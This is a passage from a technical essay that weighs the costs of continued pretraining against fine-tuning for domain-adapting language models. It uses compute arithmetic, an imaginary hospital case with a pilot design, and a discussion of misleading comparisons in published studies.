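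Memory depends on all the parameters, active or not. In a common set-up, full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and only the adapter needs the full 16 bytes per parameter. Even a rank-256 adapter with 0.7 billion parameters brings the total to only about 27 gigabytes. The 128 and 27 gigabyte totals exclude activations. LoRA also doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which saves up to a third of the operations.

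### Data, tuning and repeated work

Fine-tuning needs less computation, but its data can cost far more per token. If the 50 million tokens are 25,000 hospital notes and a clinician takes five minutes to label each one, the labelling takes about 2,080 hours. Raw text needs no labels, though someone still has to collect it, filter it and get permission to use it.

Careful selection can reduce how much raw text a model needs. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which 1 billion selected tokens gave better adaptation and less forgetting than 10 billion tokens with ordinary replay. The tenfold reduction in training tokens doesn't account for the work of selecting them.

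Tuning is harder to budget for. According to *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026), even experienced teams often spend weeks or months on trial and error. The paper's automated planner improved accuracy over earlier automated methods by an average of 25% (relative) on ten tasks. But it first chooses among retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences, so it doesn't settle whether to continue pretraining. For teams that continue pretraining, Zhou and colleagues report that predicting the learning rate and batch size from small models cut the computation spent searching for these settings by up to 92%.

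A team may also have to restore a chat model's ability to follow instructions after continued pretraining. Merging the newly trained model with the original, as Doll and colleagues did, takes almost no compute. Cursor instead trained its model further. Its continued pretraining included a phase on longer texts and a short phase of fine-tuning on coding tasks, and large-scale reinforcement learning followed.

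A model adapted by either method may soon be outdated. Jeong and colleagues point out that when they wrote, the general Llama 3 8B scored higher on a public medical leaderboard than a specialised medical model with 70 billion parameters. A team that plans to move to each new base model should budget for repeating the adaptation every time.

### When does a smaller model pay for itself?

Training costs can matter less than the cost of running the model afterwards. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares a 1-billion-parameter model that had domain text in its pretraining with a ready-made 3-billion-parameter model that only needs fine-tuning. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, and DatologyAI estimates that the savings cover the extra training cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

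The operation counts give a way to check this. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio. Suppose the smaller model has N parameters and trains on T tokens, and the larger one is k times its size. The training cost equals the saving after U tokens of use, where

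U = 6NT / (2(k − 1)N) = 3T / (k − 1)

With T = 200 billion and k = 3, U is 300 billion tokens. This leaves out the fine-tuning of both models, which is too small to matter.

DatologyAI's estimate assumes that someone else has already paid to pretrain the larger model, and that the two models perform equally well. DatologyAI doesn't give the operation counts or prices behind the estimate, so the reason for the threefold difference is uncertain. The size of the larger model may explain part of it. DatologyAI made its 3-billion-parameter model by doubling the smaller one's layers, which should at most roughly double the computation needed to run it. With k = 2, U rises to 0.6 trillion. The rest could come from prices, since a chip may do more or less useful work per hour in serving than in training.

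The assumption of equal performance matters more than either figure, and in DatologyAI's tests it held only for mathematical proofs. The larger model in the experiment was also trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas a team could download one pretrained on trillions. If the smaller model needed 2 trillion training tokens to match that one, U would be 3 trillion even with k = 3.

A hospital group that processes 10,000 notes a day, of 2,000 tokens each, uses 20 million tokens a day and would take 41 years to reach 0.3 trillion. OpenAI would have taken three days at about 100 billion tokens a day, the rate that Epoch AI quotes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Pretraining a small specialised model to save on running costs is therefore an option for companies with very heavy use.

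The calculation is more favourable for continued pretraining because T is much smaller. If training on 10 billion tokens lets a model replace one twice its size, the computation saved equals the computation spent on training after 30 billion tokens of use, or about four years for the hospital group. Doll and colleagues came close to this. In a judge's comparisons with the unadapted Qwen2.5 14B, the 7B model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.46 after adaptation, where 0.5 is a draw. However, the judge's preferences partly reflected style, and the larger model might have widened its lead with some fine-tuning of its own.

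### Finding out what the model lacks

An imaginary case, with made-up numbers, shows how a team might choose. A hospital group wants an 8-billion-parameter model to read discharge notes and list which medicines doctors stopped and why. It has 25,000 labelled notes from its main hospital and a labelled test set from a second hospital, which it keeps out of all training. With the best prompt the team can find, the model gets 61% of the main hospital's test notes right and 58% of the second hospital's.

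The team first sorts 200 of the model's errors. It can do this without training the model, by changing the input and seeing which changes fix the answer.

| Kind of error | What fixes it | Errors | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Worked examples in the prompt, or a restricted choice of answers | 80 | Fine-tuning |
| Vocabulary | Spelling out the abbreviations | 60 | A glossary in the prompt, fine-tuning or continued pretraining |
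| Facts | Adding the missing fact to the prompt | 20 | Retrieval, or training on many rewrites of the fact |
| Reasoning | None of these | 40 | Fine-tuning on worked reasoning, or a stronger model |

Sorting the errors narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Continued pretraining might help with the 60 vocabulary errors, but fine-tuning could too, because the labelled notes contain many of the same abbreviations. Some errors also have more than one cause.

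Next, the team trains a probe on the frozen model to predict whether doctors stopped a given medicine. The model processes the notes only once, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, a ninth as many as fine-tuning requires. The probe scores 88% at the main hospital and 81% at the second, while a probe trained on a model with random weights scores 62% at both. The original model evidently represents much of the information the task needs, and fine-tuning can build on it. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because full fine-tuning can succeed where a probe fails.

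Fine-tuning then raises the score to 91% at the main hospital but only 82% at the second. The group could have stopped there if both scores had been high enough for its purposes. If both had been low, a stronger base model would have been worth trying before anything else.

With a gap like this, the team needs to sort the errors again, using a separate sample of the second hospital's notes so that the test set stays unseen. Suppose the main hospital nearly always lists stopped medicines last, and the model has learned from the labelled data to copy the end of the list. The remedy for that shortcut is labelled notes from hospitals that order their lists differently. In the imaginary case, however, most of the errors involve abbreviations that the main hospital never uses, which is a reason to try continued pretraining on notes from many hospitals.

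### Running a pilot

The pilot compares three versions of the model. The first gets only fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the second gets continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens of notes from other hospitals, and the third gets it on 1 billion tokens of unrelated text, such as software manuals. Both continued pretraining runs use the same settings and the same share of replay. The team fine-tunes all three versions on the same data, tries the same three learning rates for each, and repeats the best one with two more random seeds.

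Each pretraining run takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and the 15 fine-tuning runs take 1.1 × 10²⁰, so the whole pilot costs about a fifth as much as continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Before fine-tuning | Main hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 82.0 |
| Unrelated text | 90.8 | 82.4 |
| Notes from other hospitals | 91.5 | 85.2 |

The notes add 2.8 points over unrelated text at the second hospital, and this is the gain the team can credit to the domain. Whether it is larger than chance would produce depends on the size of the test set. For two independent scores near 82%, the usual 95% range for chance differences is up to about 3.4 points with 1,000 test notes and 1.5 points with 5,000. The range is narrower if the team tests both models on the same notes and compares the results note by note.

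If both kinds of text had helped equally, the extra training itself would probably be the cause, and better fine-tuning settings might give the same gain with less compute. If the hospital notes had helped only at the main hospital, they would probably be too similar to that hospital's own, and the group would need more varied sources. If neither had helped anywhere, the group would have a reason to stop, though a weaker one if the pilot was very short.

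A pilot run of a billion tokens may not show the full benefit of continued pretraining. If the model gains knowledge at the median speed that Doll and colleagues measured, a billion tokens produces about half of the eventual gain. The stability gap can also lower scores early in a run. Repeating the pilot with several token counts shows whether the gain is still growing.

Cursor ran a pilot much like this before training Composer 2. It continued pretraining the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B at three levels of compute, then fine-tuned each version on a small dataset and put it through the same reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Three versions of one model is a small sample, but the pilot measured the quality of the final coding agent, which is what Cursor cared about. *EvoLM* (2025) uses a similar design for research,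 continuing pretraining on 2 to 42 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### How long should the full run be?

Few thresholds have been published, and most come from a single domain. For clinical models, Doll and colleagues suggest training on 2 to 3 billion tokens for a suitable style and more for factual knowledge. They recommend models of 3 to 7 billion parameters as a reasonable compromise, because the judged gain per operation fell about tenfold from their smallest models to their largest. Where factual precision matters most, they doubt that continued pretraining alone is the best tool and suggest adding retrieval.

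A team can also fit its own curve. Most formulas for this assume that every base model had the same amount of pretraining, which makes them unreliable for a model trained much longer than the ones in the pilot. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) include the amount of pretraining in the formula in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*. They adapted English and Arabic models to French. Fitted to results from models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, their formula predicted the French loss of models pretrained on 279 more accurately than a formula without that term. They also used it to look for an amount of new text and a share of replay that would meet limits on compute and forgetting.

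In the imaginary case, the group has about 3 billion tokens of notes from other hospitals. It could train on 4 billion tokens in total, made up of all these notes and some replay. This would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations and cost about $400, so the decision depends much more on privacy, staff time and the work of restoring the model's instruction-following than on the computation.

### Comparisons that mislead

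Many published comparisons lack the controls in this pilot. Jeong and colleagues reviewed how developers first evaluated nine medical language and vision-language models. None of the developers had tested whether the gains were statistically significant, and three had not compared their model with its own base model. In one case, the developers fine-tuned their medical model on exam questions and compared it with a rival that was only prompted. For a fair comparison, each model needs its own best prompt and an equal search for training settings.

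Test questions can also leak into the training data. Three of the ten medical language models had trained on question sets commonly used to test medical knowledge, so Jeong and colleagues left those models out of that part of the comparison. Leakage is harder to detect when the base model's training data are secret. Doll and colleagues translated English tests into German to avoid exact copies of questions in the training data, but they warn that a model may still benefit from seeing the originals.

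Cursor avoids the problem by building tests from its own engineers' coding sessions. These tests are also closer to real work, with a median task that changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has a much shorter description. A hospital could use recent notes that have never been online for the same purpose. However, outsiders can't check the results of a private test.

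Testing a model before fine-tuning can make continued pretraining look better or worse than it is. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested did significantly worse than their base models in 56.7% of comparisons and better in 26.7%. Nearly all of these differences disappeared after fine-tuning. If a team plans to fine-tune the model anyway, only its performance after fine-tuning matters.

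A gain after continued pretraining may come from the extra training rather than from the domain data. Peña and Herbold therefore argue for comparing pretraining methods under fixed token and compute budgets. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tests for this effect. Its method adds selected general examples to 1,000 domain examples, which means many more training steps. To see whether the steps alone explained the improvement, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on only the domain examples for 30 passes instead of 3. The average score rose only from 68.7 to 69.5, and scores fell on several tasks, while their method still scored clearly higher.

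Adapting a model to irrelevant text works as a control only if the text really is irrelevant. Gururangan and colleagues used vocabulary overlap to choose theirs, and picked biomedical papers for the two review tasks. News shares far more vocabulary with reviews, and on film sentiment a model adapted to news scored 0.9 points higher than the one adapted to biomedical papers. Using news as the control would have made the domain's contribution look less than half as large.

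Loss can be just as misleading if the models aren't predicting the same text. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection*, replay lowered the training loss without improving adaptation, because general text is familiar and easy to predict. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* also found that perplexity was an unreliable sign of progress while Llama 2 7B trained on a series of domains. Cursor got its more encouraging result by measuring every version's loss at the same point, after fine-tuning. A team that uses loss to choose between models should measure it on the same held-out domain text, and confirm the choice by testing the models on the task itself.
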